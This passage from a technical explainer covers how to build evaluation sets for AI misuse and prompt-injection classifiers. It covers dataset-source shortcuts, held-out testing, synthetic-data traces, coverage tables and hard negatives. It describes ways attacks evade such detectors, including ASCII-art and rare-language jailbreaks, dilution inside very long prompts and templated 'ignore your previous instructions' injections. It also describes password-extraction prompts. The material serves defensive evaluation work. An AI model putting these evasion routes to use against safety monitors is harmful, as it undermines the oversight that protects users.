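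Source confounding may also explain the high scores on APIGraph, one of the two datasets in the earlier comparison of VirusTotal thresholds. Chow and colleagues found that 99.99% of its harmless apps were on Google Play, while 82% of its malware was in VirusShare, a collection of malware samples, and only 10% was on Google Play. In Transcendent, where detectors score lower, about half the malware was on Google Play.

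### The same fault in collections of prompts

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, looked for the fault in 18 public datasets that researchers use for classifiers of malicious prompts. Fomin combined them into a benchmark of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. "Malicious" here covers more than misuse by the user. It includes harmful requests and jailbreaks, but also attempts to extract secrets from an AI system and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in emails, web pages or other material that an AI agent reads.

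Fomin merged two of the datasets because they were so alike. Of the 17 that remained, six contained only malicious prompts, five contained only harmless ones, and six contained both. Based on the sizes and proportions that Fomin lists, a classifier that only recognised which dataset a prompt came from, and always guessed that dataset's more common label, would be right for about 90% of the prompts. Always guessing "harmless" would be right for 53%.

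Some of the datasets are also very easy to recognise. Mosscap consists of about 10,000 attempts to make a model reveal a password. All of them start with the same system message, which contains the password LIGHTHOUSE and an instruction never to reveal it. A classifier that flagged that message would get every Mosscap prompt right.

Ordinary cross-validation cannot expose this. It shuffles all the prompts together, divides them into (usually) five parts, and tests on each part a classifier trained on the other four, so every dataset appears on both sides. Fomin compared it with leave-one-dataset-out evaluation:

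1. Set one dataset aside, for example HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests.
2. Train a new classifier on the other 16.
3. Use it to score every prompt in HarmBench. Since all of these are malicious, its accuracy is the same as its recall.
4. Repeat until each of the 17 datasets has had its turn.
5. Combine the scores from all the rounds and compute a single AUC.

The classifier was a linear probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Its AUC was 0.996 under cross-validation but 0.912 on a dataset it had not seen in training, a gap of 8.4 points. Probes on three other open models had gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points, although each had an AUC above 0.99 under cross-validation. The official test sets that come with some of the datasets did not show this gap either. The Llama probe reached an AUC of 0.997 on them because their prompts come from the same sources as the training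 prompts.

Individual results varied widely around the average. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on the jayavibhav dataset, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on safeguard. The probe caught 90.8% of the prompts in AdvBench but 42.8% of those in HarmBench, although both consist largely of plain harmful requests. The most extreme result was on InjecAgent, a set of prompt injections, where the Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks and the probe on the smallest model, Qwen-3.5-2B, caught none.

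In the mixed datasets, recognising the source is not enough to determine the label. Fomin calculated a gap of 12.5 points across five of them, leaving out one that was 95% malicious. This figure is a weighted average over datasets, not a difference in pooled AUC, so it is not good evidence that the gap is larger on mixed datasets than on the whole benchmark. But it does rule out the simplest explanation, that the whole gap comes from datasets with only one label.

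### Looking for the shortcuts

Fomin then tried to find the shortcuts using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. A simple classifier using these features identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 5.6% for guessing. This shows that the information was available to the probe, but not that the probe used it.

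For that question, Fomin defined the retention of a feature as

*r* = minᵢ (*w*₍₋ᵢ₎ / *w*),

where *w* is the feature's weight in a classifier trained on every dataset and *w*₍₋ᵢ₎ is its weight when dataset *i* is missing. If a feature's weight is 2.0 in the full classifier and falls to 0.5 without Mosscap, its retention is at most 0.25, and most of its apparent value depended on Mosscap. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below 0.5. (The share depends on the cutoff, and ranges from 14% to 56% for cutoffs between 0.3 and 0.7.)

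Removing all 14 features changed the probe's AUC by only 0.1 point because other features carried much the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

Seven attempts to repair the classifier also failed. The table gives the change in performance on unseen datasets.

| Repair | Change, in points |
|---|---|
| Train the classifier to hide the dataset's identity from a second classifier | +0.4 |
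| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give small datasets more weight, two versions | −1.0 and −0.5 |
| Balance the kinds of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance harmful and harmless prompts | 0.0 |
| Delete the shortcut features (on Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

The second repair raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one dataset and lowered it by 34.4 on another, whereas removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing. The directions that identify a dataset seem to overlap with those that identify an attack, so a developer cannot simply remove the dataset directions without losing information about attacks. Fomin did not tune the repairs exhaustively, and better ones may exist. For now, a builder has more reason to fix the data than to hope that a training method will compensate for its flaws.

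### How much of the gap is a change of task

Fomin works at Zenity, which sells security for AI agents and has an interest in persuading customers that published benchmark scores are unreliable. The paper also compares the probe with guard models from other developers. But the main result lowers the score of Fomin's own classifier, and the datasets are public.

A more serious difficulty is that the 17 datasets do not all pose the same task. Some of the attacks in BIPIA, a set of prompt injections, tell the model to do something harmless but unrelated to the user's request. They count as malicious because a third party planted them. A classifier trained on requests for weapons and stolen passwords could learn its training data's definition of "malicious" perfectly and still misclassify these attacks. When Fomin included BIPIA in the mixed-dataset calculation, the gap rose from 12.5 points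 to 41.1.

Fomin also left out whole kinds of attack instead of single datasets. Accuracy on plain harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6% with both AdvBench and HarmBench missing from training, which was a real change of task. But accuracy fell only from 70.8% to 69.8% on jailbreaks and from 62.3% to 61.6% on hidden instructions. In those two groups, training on one dataset had barely helped the classifier with another of the same kind. Perhaps it had learned each dataset's peculiarities, or perhaps datasets that share a category have little else in common.

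The combined AUC also compares scores from different classifiers, one per dataset, as though they were on the same scale. Their scales differ somewhat, since the best threshold was 0.01 for some datasets and 0.73 for another. The 8.4 points therefore reflect a mix of shortcuts, real changes of task and differences in scale, in unknown proportions.

*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), a follow-up from the same company, addresses part of this problem. David and Fomin compared the malicious prompts in each unseen dataset with one shared pool of harmless prompts. They also added a short instruction after the user's prompt, asking the model to classify it, and applied the probe to the activations there. This raised the average AUC on unseen datasets by 3.8 points for Llama and 3.2 for Gemma, but only 0.6 for Qwen, whose scores were already high. The labels "A" and "B" worked about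 as well as "malicious" and "benign". Part of the loss was evidently avoidable without new training data, but this does not show that shortcuts had caused it, and David and Fomin don't claim to have closed the gap.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), who had no product to sell, found the same pattern in *False Sense of Security*. They trained probes on one harmless dataset and one harmful dataset at a time. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-back examples from those two sources, but on HarmBench, which they had not seen, their recall was between 0% and 30.5% across seven models. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, did nearly as well as the probes on the familiar sources, with accuracy mostly above 95%. If word counts are enough to separate two datasets, a high score on those datasets is poor evidence that a classifier can detect harm.

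Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful prompts to be harmless while keeping their form. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of the rewritten prompts. When GPT-4o paraphrased the same harmless requests into a different form, the probes correctly passed at least 82.7% of them. This comparison is the closest AI equivalent of the play.google.com result, because it changes the form while holding the meaning fairly constant. However, GPT-4o has its own style, which may be closer to that of the harmless datasets.

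Liu (2026) found similar evidence in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, which tested 15 downloadable detectors on prompt injections. At a false positive rate of 1%, a detector called PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA and 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for AI agents. PIGuard had been trained on other examples from BIPIA. Its training data also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions in InjecAgent, but only as short prompts. When Liu placed all 62 inside the kind of output that an agent receives from its tools, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with attacks it had seen and 55.8% of those with attacks it had not, so training on an attack's wording did not help once the surrounding text was unfamiliar.

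All of these tests concern text that goes into an AI system. There is much less evidence on whether response classifiers learn the source of an answer, but the sources are certainly recognisable, which is the main requirement for this to happen.

### Traces of the model that wrote the examples

When builders fill gaps with synthetic examples, the model that writes them is also a source. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to five chat models and trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each. The classifier identified which model wrote a new answer 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Shuffling the words in each answer reduced accuracy only to 88.9%. When the researchers replaced every word with a placeholder, leaving only formatting such as headings and bold text, accuracy was still 73.1%.

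These were answers to ordinary questions. But if a model writes a dataset's harmful examples and people write the harmless ones, the same traces reveal the label.

Waibl and colleagues seem to have encountered this problem. In their first run, a small model from the company Mistral caught about 97% of the harmful examples and won by a wide margin. They doubted the result because an uncensored Mistral model had written the synthetic examples. After they had a different model paraphrase the 380 synthetic harmful prompts, the Mistral supervisor's detection rate fell to 94%. No other supervisor's score changed materially, so paraphrasing had not simply made the prompts harder to detect.

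The three-point drop understates the effect on the rewritten prompts, because most of the set had not changed. If the percentages refer to all 1,100 harmful prompts, the supervisor detected about 33 fewer, which is 9% of the rewritten ones.

The cause of the drop is less certain. Nobody had trained the supervisor on this dataset, so it could not have learned from it that text by a Mistral model was harmful. Waibl and colleagues suggest that related models represent text in similar ways and can detect each other's patterns. Harmful requests may also have been easier for the supervisor to detect when a related model had phrased them. The result comes from one model and an early version of the test. In the final version, synthetic prompts were still slightly easier than the others for 20 of 24 supervisors, but the Mistral models had no special advantage.

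A classifier trained on synthetic examples is at greater risk because it can learn to associate the generating model's trace with a label. This matters in practice, since Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on synthetic data. If a developer uses one model to write both the training set and the evaluation set, the classifier could get an excellent score partly by recognising that model's writing.

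Paraphrasing does not reliably hide which model wrote an answer. Sun and colleagues had another model paraphrase the answers and trained their classifier again, and it still identified the original author 91.4% of the time, or 91.8% when the answers were translated into Chinese. Only summaries hid the author reasonably well, lowering accuracy to 58.1%, but a summary of a harmful answer may leave out the harmful part. These classifiers were trained to identify the author and a misuse classifier is not, so the figures show how much of the author's trace remains in the text, not how much it would distort a test.

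Having the same model write both classes is safer. Waibl and colleagues did this for the responses in their prompt–response pairs. Their prompt set had no synthetic text among the harmless examples, so the paraphrasing had to remove more differences between the classes.

### Checks for builders

The builder can check for this problem by training a simple classifier to name the source of each example. Sun and colleagues trace this idea to "Name That Dataset", an experiment on image collections that Torralba and Efros published in 2011. High accuracy is harmless if every source contains the same proportion of harmful examples, so the builder should also calculate how often the source alone gives the right label, as in the 90% figure for Fomin's benchmark. Length, formatting and word counts are also worth testing as predictors of the label. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) lists the correlation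 with length among the diagnostics for its own detector, most of which have a numerical pass mark.

**Swap the sources.** This requires harmful and harmless examples from each source, but it works on a finished classifier, without any retraining. Suppose a classifier flags these (invented) shares of four groups:

| | From the forum | From the chat log |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 92% | 45% |
| Harmless | 60% | 2% |

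A builder who collected only harmful forum posts and harmless logged prompts would report a recall of 92% and a false positive rate of 2%. On harmful logged prompts and harmless forum posts, the same classifier has a recall of 45% and a false positive rate of 60%. Even a few dozen examples from each of the missing groups would reveal a difference that large.

**Holding out a source.** Developers can use Fomin's procedure on their own classifiers, training once for each source with that source left out. This takes minutes for a linear probe but may be impractical for a large language model. If two datasets share a method of construction, leaving out only one of them makes the test too easy, as Fomin points out. Outsiders cannot retrain the classifier, so they need sources that its developer did not use, and often they cannot tell which those are. Only two of the 15 detectors that Liu tested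 had enough published information about their training data to check. In either case, the builder should apply one threshold to every source, as Goehausen and Sousa did across 16 benchmarks, and report the results for each source separately. Choosing the best threshold for each source would hide the problem, because a deployed classifier receives prompts with no indication of which dataset they resemble.

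Chow and colleagues recommend that harmless apps and malware come from the same stores in the same proportions. Researchers who use several stores should sample from each one separately and report the result for each. Liu achieved something similar for agents by running a fixed series of actions in a clean environment, running it again after planting attacks, and labelling as malicious only the outputs that had changed. The harmful and harmless examples therefore have the same format and subject matter.

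Matching sources discards useful information when the source is a real clue. Malware is more common in some app stores than in others, and a company that protects phones might reasonably consider which store an app came from. Arp and colleagues accept that a spurious correlation in one setting can be a valid signal in another, and advise researchers to define the detector's purpose beforehand. The source website is rarely a legitimate clue for a classifier meant to judge a text's content, and in use the classifier will see prompts from one product anyway.

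Matching the sources also doesn't remove shortcuts within the attacks themselves. Prismor, one of the detectors Liu tested, caught 72.2% of the attacks in AgentDojo but only 15.2% in a second set of simulated tasks, although Liu had matched the sources in both. Unlike the attacks in the second set, those in AgentDojo follow a few templates that address the model directly, with phrases such as "ignore your previous instructions", and resemble Prismor's training prompts. A builder who has matched the sources should still hold out some attack templates.

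## Covering malware families and kinds of misuse

Attacks that share a template are easy to collect by the hundred, and if they dominate an evaluation set, they dominate its total recall too. That total is a weighted average,

*R* = *p*₁*r*₁ + *p*₂*r*₂ + …,

where each *p* is one group's share of the harmful examples and each *r* is the recall within that group. Take an (invented) malware detector that catches 98% of a common family and 10% of a rare one. If the common family supplies 90% of the malware in the set, total recall is 89%. If each family supplies half, it is 54%.

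Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. Sampling families in proportion to how often they occur estimates how much malware the detector would stop in use, provided the collection resembles what users encounter. Sampling them equally is better for finding the families the detector misses, because each rare family then has enough examples to measure its recall reliably. Equal sampling also makes sense when rare attacks do the most damage.

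A builder who knows how common each family is can sample the families equally, measure recall for each, and then compute *R* by weighting those recalls by the families' natural shares. A natural sample can't replace the equal one, because it may contain only two or three files from a rare family, too few to measure recall reliably.

### 670 usable families from 44 million reports

Sampling malware families equally takes a lot of data. Dambra and colleagues wanted 1,000 families of Windows malware with 100 samples each. They went through more than 44 million new VirusTotal reports, collected over 82 days between August 2021 and March 2022. After cleaning up the family names, they had 227,296 samples from 13,894 families, but only 780 families had at least 100 samples. They then ran the samples on an isolated machine and dropped those that did nothing, which left 670 families. This set covers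 only part of Windows malware, because the machine could not run 64-bit programs or click through installers.

Few researchers had tried to cover so many families. Dambra and colleagues list 24 earlier studies of Windows malware and give the number of families for only six. The other 18 only separated malware from harmless programs. Researchers can do this, and measure how well it works, without knowing which families are in the data.

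The detectors' results varied widely by malware family. One detector used static features, which can be read from a file without running it, and another used dynamic features, which describe what the program does when it runs.

| | Static features | Dynamic features |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.957 | 0.926 |
| Families detected without error | 242 of 670 | 465 of 670 |
| Recall on the worst family | 0.40 | 0.00 |

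The static detector did better overall. The dynamic one detected almost twice as many families perfectly but missed at least ten completely. In a set where every family has an equal share, ten families make up only 1.5% of the malware, so a detector could miss all ten and still have a recall of 98.5%.

Four of the ten families that were hardest for the static detector to catch were viruses in the strict sense, programs that attach their code to harmless files. Most of an infected file therefore is harmless and looks harmless. The other six were grayware. Reporting recall by type of malware would have shown only part of this, because recall was 0.885 for viruses as a whole but 0.40 for one virus family, Pioneer.

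### Families that the detector has never seen

Dambra and colleagues also tested their detectors on malware from outside the 670 families, and compared two ways of choosing the training data. The equal version took 24 or 25 samples from each family. The unbalanced version copied the proportions of Motif, an earlier public dataset in which 29% of the families have a single sample and another 41% have two to five. These are the accuracies of the static detector:

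| Training malware | Familiar families | No family name | Unseen families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (16,611 samples) | 0.957 | 0.943 | 0.815 |
| Unbalanced (4,821 samples) | 0.960 | 0.810 | 0.653 |

The unseen families are about 1,500 small ones that fell below the threshold of 100 samples each and total 18,000 samples. The other outside set, the "singletons", appears to consist of 16,500 samples that antivirus engines gave only generic names. Some of these may well belong to families in the training data. That could explain why the detector with equal training did almost as well on them as on familiar malware, and it makes 0.815 the better estimate of performance on new families.

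Both outside sets contain only malware, so accuracy on them is the same as recall, and a detector that flagged every file would score 1.0. At least 20 engines had flagged each sample. The results therefore don't measure false alarms or the detection of malware that most engines miss.

The lower score in the second row may reflect a smaller share of malware in the training data as well as the neglect of small families. The unbalanced training set had less than a third as much malware as the balanced one but the same 16,611 harmless programs, so malware fell from half of the training data to 22%. A detector trained on proportionally less malware usually labels fewer files malicious, and because the test contains only malware, every missed detection lowers the score.

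The paper reports no fair control, which would have been an equal training set of the same size, with about seven samples per family. In its own tests, cutting equal training data from 80 samples per family to 50 made no real difference (an F1 of 0.958 against 0.960), but those tests used familiar families and far more than 4,821 samples. The neglected families probably account for some of the gap of 13 to 16 points, but how much is unknown.

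For somebody building an evaluation set, the first column matters more than the explanation. On familiar families, the two versions of the detector performed almost equally well, with the one with unbalanced training very slightly ahead. Only testing on the outside sets showed that this version was much worse at recognising other malware.

Testing on unseen families also changed which features performed best. With equal training, the dynamic detector scored lower than the static one on familiar families (0.929 against 0.957) but higher on unseen ones (0.898 against 0.815). Dambra and colleagues suggest that static features identify known samples precisely, while behaviour generalises better across families.

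### Measuring family overlap

Most evaluation sets mix familiar and new families. Chow and colleagues measure this mix by family overlap, the share of the malware in a test period that belongs to families already present in the training data. They computed it for each month in APIGraph and Transcendent, the two Android datasets described earlier, training on data from 2014 and testing on data from 2015 to 2018.

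The number of families in a dataset is a poor description of its coverage. APIGraph and Transcendent have similar numbers of apps for 2014 to 2018 (241,611 and 259,230) and of families in their full collections (484 and 492). But new families steadily replaced the old ones in Transcendent, while the overlap in families over time showed no clear trend in APIGraph.

A little arithmetic shows how much overlap can matter. If *o* is the overlap, total recall is

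*R* = *o* × *r*(familiar) + (1 − *o*) × *r*(new).

Dambra and colleagues report a recall of 0.957 for familiar malware families and 0.815 for unseen ones. At these rates, the same detector would have an overall recall of 0.94 if 90% of the malware in the test set came from familiar families, and 0.86 if 30% did, even with every label correct.

Chow and colleagues suggest this may be one reason all five of their detectors did better on APIGraph. They did not isolate its effect, and the two datasets also differ in their app stores and VirusTotal thresholds.

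Overlap can also change when researchers repeat the same sampling procedure at a different time. Chow and colleagues redrew Transcendent's malware for the same years, three times from AndroZoo as it stood in 2019 and three times as it stood in 2025. The 2025 draws had higher overlap for 2017 and 2018 because old malware keeps reappearing and entering the collection late. Builders should therefore publish the overlap with the score or, better, report recall separately for familiar and new families. Both depend on family names, which can change, as the earlier example of relabelled samples showed.

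### What corresponds to a family in AI misuse

A harmful request belongs to several groups at once, whereas a malware sample belongs, at least in principle, to only one family. For example, someone might ask in Zulu for ransomware, inside a role-play story, in the tenth message of a conversation. The kind of harm, attack technique, language, length and number of turns can each affect whether a classifier detects the request.

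Kinds of harm are closer to broad types of malware, such as viruses and worms, than to malware families. "Cyber", for example, covers requests that share only their subject. A jailbreak template that people copy and adapt is much more like a family, because the adapted versions share text as well as purpose. Breaking results down by harm alone could therefore hide a template that always gets past the classifier, just as the figure for viruses hid Pioneer.

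A builder can measure whether a property deserves its own breakdown, and harm clearly does. Waibl and colleagues tested 24 supervisors on prompts in 11 categories of harm, and the table shows four of them.

| Supervisor | All harmful prompts | Highest category | Lowest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 89.5% | Cyber, 99.8% | Hate speech, 64.4% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 74.1% | Physical harm and harm to minors, 95.0% | Harmful manipulation, 38.0% |
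| Llama Guard 4 | 70.4% | Harm to minors, 87.2% | Hate speech, 42.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | Harm to minors, 95.0% | Self-harm, 38.2% |

Waibl and colleagues say a system has a blind spot in a category if its recall there is at least 20 points below its overall recall. They found 30 blind spots among 494 combinations of system and category across prompts and responses. With about 100 examples per category, each recall figure has an uncertainty of roughly plus or minus nine points, so some of the blind spots that barely meet the threshold may be noise.

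A low figure doesn't always mean the classifier is at fault. The hardest category on average was "integrity and quality", which includes plagiarism, academic dishonesty and spam, and some developers may not want to block all of that. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had no policy to apply, only a one-line instruction to decide whether the prompt was harmful. A builder should check that a classifier is supposed to cover a category before counting its misses there.

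A classifier that does poorly on one category of prompts may still do well on responses in that category. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 38.2% of the self-harm prompts but 89.0% of the self-harm exchanges, perhaps because an answer that explains how to do it is less ambiguous than the question. So someone building an output test can't assume its weak categories will match those of an input test.

Technique makes at least as much difference. When Waibl and colleagues wrote prompts in ASCII art (large letters built from keyboard characters), median recall across 19 supervisors was 11.6%. Only two supervisors caught more than half of these prompts, and both also flagged most of the harmless ones.

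### BELLS-O: many harms in short prompts

The set behind these results, BELLS-O, is a good example of equal sampling. Waibl and colleagues collected 100 harmful prompts for each of 11 categories:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyber
- harm to minors
- harmful manipulation
- hate speech
- illegal activities
- integrity and quality
- physical harm
- privacy
- self-harm
- sexual content

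The list of misuse types was matched to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which names weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation among its main risks. The remaining types came from earlier taxonomies.

For most categories, 30 of the 100 prompts are handwritten, 40 come from existing datasets and 30 are synthetic. For ethical reasons, no prompts about harm to minors were handwritten for the set. Existing datasets also had too few usable prompts on that subject and on integrity, so those two categories contain more synthetic text. Another 300 prompts are harmless. The output set pairs the same prompts with synthetic responses but leaves out hate speech. Hate speech prompts are mostly statements, and a model's reply tends to agree with them without adding anything harmful that an output filter could detect.

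When every category gets an equal share of the test set, a harm's weight depends on where somebody drew the category boundaries. Splitting a category into four gives it four times the weight in the total score. Waibl and colleagues rejected some older taxonomies because they had several entries for cyberattacks but only one for assault, drug offences and harassment combined. In BELLS-O, all weapons of mass destruction count for as much as plagiarism and spam. Equal shares are fine for finding weak spots, but a developer worried about biological weapons should pay little attention to the total score and will want more than the few dozen biology prompts that a share of 100 prompts is likely to include.

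The jailbreak set has a less obvious imbalance. Waibl and colleagues took 720 prompts from the input set, 620 of them harmful, and rewrote each in nine ways (74 translations into rarer languages failed their checks). Six of the nine disguise the text, for example with codes, symbols or a rare language. Two bury the request among harmless questions. All five psychological techniques, including role-play and appeals to authority, share the ninth, because a language model has to write a new scenario for each prompt, which is expensive. Disguised text therefore makes up about two thirds of the set and psychological tricks about a ninth. Nothing suggests that real attackers divide their efforts this way, so the results for each technique are more useful than the combined result.

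A set can also be large without covering much. The project's second jailbreak set contains 9,069 prompts, made by combining 148 building blocks in 843 ways. But Waibl and colleagues applied these combinations to only 11 requests, one for each of ten harms and one harmless, so the set tests many techniques on very few subjects. Their error margins account for this, which is why GPT-5.4's recall of 91.8% on more than 8,000 harmful prompts still has an interval from 83.7% to 99.8%.

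Waibl and colleagues acknowledge that BELLS-O does not include multi-turn conversations, attacks automatically optimised against a particular model, AI agents, real traffic or borderline requests.

Testing a classifier on only one format can hide its failures, as an earlier version of the project shows. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) arranged its prompts in a grid by degree of harm and sophistication of attack. LLM Guard, an open-source tool, recognised some elaborate jailbreaks, but on harmful requests with no jailbreak it caught nothing in nine of 11 categories. This is a less serious failure for a tool designed to detect jailbreaks, and the newer benchmark tests such detectors only on that task. Still, a company that had seen only the jailbreak score might have believed that the tool would also catch a plain request for a bomb recipe.

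### Nine tests for one kind of harm

In contrast to BELLS-O, the tests that Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in January 2026 cover only one harm, cyberattacks, and only prompts, but they are split into nine sets. Four sets contain harmless text: short everyday prompts, very long ones, short security discussions that resemble attacks, and multi-turn discussions of the same kind. The other five contain attacks.

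The researchers made the very long attacks by combining a harmful request with entire code repositories, placing the request at the beginning, at the end or just before the last repository. They made the harmless long prompts in a similar way, and these average more than 900,000 tokens. The table shows the share of attacks that each of four classifiers missed.

| Attack set | Attention probe | Same probe, also trained on long prompts | Rolling-window probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
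|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10.0% | 9.4% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Multi-turn | 35.9% | 29.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Very long | 87.9% | 1.3% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 3.3% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Machine-written jailbreaks | 43.4% | 35.5% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The attention probe missed 10% of the short attacks and 88% of the very long ones. The simplest probe, which averages a score over all tokens, missed 99% of the long attacks because harmless tokens dilute the score. Suppose that 100 tokens of a harmful request score +5 each and harmless tokens score −1. The request alone averages +5, but adding 900,000 harmless tokens lowers the average to almost exactly −1. An attention probe gives more weight to the tokens that seem relevant, but its weights must still add up to one over the whole prompt, so 900,000 slightly relevant tokens can outweigh 100 very relevant ones.

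The rolling-window probe averages over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest average, which solves most of the problem without long prompts in the training data. Adding them also works, but training then took 22 times as much compute.

Kramár and colleagues set the threshold using only short prompts, and the attention probe then flagged none of the long harmless prompts. A lower threshold for long prompts might have caught more attacks with few false positives.

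Builders can't predict which attack formats will be hard for a classifier to detect just by checking which were absent from its training data. The attention probe was trained without any jailbreaks but missed only 2.4% of the known ones, a lower rate than for plain short attacks. It missed over a third of multi-turn attacks, a format that was in its training data, though with only 41 examples.

The same results also show how thoroughly a summary can hide a gap. Here are three ways to reduce the attention probe's results to one number:

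| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Misses among all attack prompts pooled together | about 6% |
| Plain average of the five miss rates | 36% |
| The paper's weighted error, including false alarms | 3.5% |

The pooled figure is low because about 17,100 of roughly 19,200 attack prompts are known jailbreaks, the set on which the probe does best. These counts exclude the long prompts that the researchers discarded because they were built from requests in the training data. The weighted error is low because it counts a false alarm rate on everyday prompts ten times as heavily as a miss rate.

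That weighting is sensible for a company with very few attackers among its users. But under an earlier version, which gave misses even less weight, the attention probe and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same error, 0.94%. At those settings, the probe missed 92% of the very long attacks, while Gemini missed 13%. Kramár and colleagues reported the results for every set, so readers can see this difference.

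The harmless examples need the same coverage as the attacks. One experimental probe caught every very long attack, but it also flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. The researchers would have missed these false positives if they had tested only long attacks.

### Drawing up a coverage table

A builder can look for such gaps before running any classifier by counting the examples for each combination of harm and format. Here is an invented set of 900 harmful prompts, with the number a classifier caught in each cell.

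| | Short request | Conversation | Very long prompt | All formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 180 of 200 | 40 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 88% |
| Biological weapons | 190 of 200 | 80 of 100 | none tested | 90% |
| Fraud | 170 of 200 | 45 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 85% |
| All harms | 90% | 83% | 85% | 88% |

The classifier does well on the set's biological weapons examples and almost as well on its very long prompts, but the set has no very long prompts about biological weapons. This gap can't be seen from the totals alone. Biological weapons have the best total of the three harms partly because the hardest format is missing from that row.

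Suppose the true recall in the empty cell is 10%. The plain average of the eight tested cells is 86%, and adding the ninth lowers it to 78%. Even 78% would be misleading, because people who want help with a weapon do not choose a format at random. They can try different formats until one works, then tell others. For a harm this serious, the lowest cell in the row is a better guide than the average.

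The real evidence is close to this example. BELLS-O covers weapons of mass destruction but has no set of very long prompts, and Kramár and colleagues' very long prompts concern only cyberattacks. Neither paper tests a request for a biological weapon hidden in a million tokens of other text, though reading both can give the impression that each problem has been dealt with. The rolling-window probe would probably help in that case too, because dilution doesn't depend on the subject of the request, but this hasn't been measured.

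A builder cannot fill every cell. BELLS-O's 11 harms and 13 techniques already make 143 combinations. Adding three lengths, five languages and a choice between single prompts and conversations would raise that to 4,290, and at 100 examples each the builder would need 429,000 harmful examples. Programs can produce many of them by applying each technique to the same requests, but the result would again be thousands of prompts about 11 subjects.

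A more realistic plan is to test every harm as a short, plain request and every format with at least one harm, then spend the remaining effort on the combinations that could do the most damage. The published table should mark the other combinations as "not tested", because reporting only an average would hide those gaps.

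## Choosing the harmless examples

A classifier's false positive rate depends on which harmless examples it is tested on. Kramár and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on several kinds of harmless prompt, using the same instructions for spotting cyberattack requests each time. The model flagged 0.3% of short everyday prompts, 14.09% of short security questions that resemble attacks, and 19.67% of harmless conversations about security. Researchers call harmless examples that resemble harmful ones hard negatives.

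If *h* is the share of hard negatives among the short harmless prompts, the total rate is

FPR = (1 − *h*) × 0.3% + *h* × 14.09%.

The classifier's false positive rate is 0.44% when hard negatives make up 1% of the harmless examples and 7.2% when they make up 50%. Whoever builds the evaluation set chooses this share, *h*, often without thinking about it, so two published rates are comparable only if they were measured on comparable harmless examples.

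### Where goodware comes from

The easiest way to collect goodware, or harmless software, is to take files that no antivirus engine flags. Some of these are malware that the engines don't detect yet, which is why Dambra and colleagues avoided the method. It also leaves out every harmless program that an engine has wrongly flagged, and those are probably the most likely to cause false alarms in a new detector. Files that come with Windows are less likely to be malware, but they all come from one company, so a detector may learn to recognize that company's software rather than harmless software in general.

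Dambra and colleagues instead took programs from Chocolatey, a moderated collection, and these had more than 1,400 different signers, from small companies to Microsoft and Oracle. The set is far more varied than Windows alone, though it leaves out software that companies write for their own use.

The goodware also excludes hacking and scanning tools. A false positive rate measured on it is a fair estimate for reputable programs with a clean record, but a network administrator who uses scanning tools all day should expect more false alarms.

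Testing on computers in real use avoids this selection. *Prudent Practices for Designing Malware Experiments* (Rossow, Dietrich and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 36 papers that relied on running malware. It considered such tests essential for measuring false alarms, but only half of the 20 papers on malware detection included one. However, nobody has checked what is on a computer in real use. In eight papers, researchers used a university network only to measure false alarms, although their detectors should also have found any malware there. In such a test, correctly identifying an infected computer counts as a false alarm. The jailbreaks that Piet and colleagues found among WildChat's "harmless" prompts would have caused the same error.

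Goodware can also end up among the malware, where it inflates the miss rate. Rossow and colleagues examined 44,958 files submitted to a public malware analysis service in January 2011. They found 2,027 of the files on two lists of known software, and 67.5% of those had no antivirus detections, which gave a lower bound of 3.0% goodware. Their upper bound was 33%, the share of scanned files that no engine flagged. A perfect detector tested on this collection would therefore seem to miss between 3% and 33% of the malware. Of the nine surveyed papers for which this was a risk, only four had removed the goodware.

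Rossow and colleagues also checked whether researchers explained their false alarms. About a third of the 25 papers that reported false positive rates gave only the numbers, so readers can't judge whether a different collection of goodware would produce more false alarms.

### Ordinary prompts and hard negatives

Kramár and colleagues drew their ordinary short prompts from user traffic, with personal details removed, and from material that other teams had prepared for unrelated purposes. The test set contains only coding prompts. Cybersecurity experts selected and labelled the short hard negatives, which include requests to explain how attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017, to review code for weaknesses, and to help with exercises on security training sites. The multi-turn hard negatives are synthetic conversations that imitate attacks spread over several messages, but no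 malicious purpose emerges in them.

The table shows how often five classifiers flagged these prompts, with their miss rate on short attacks for comparison.

| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts | Short hard negatives | Multi-turn hard negatives | Short attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 19.7% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 13.1% | 16.0% |
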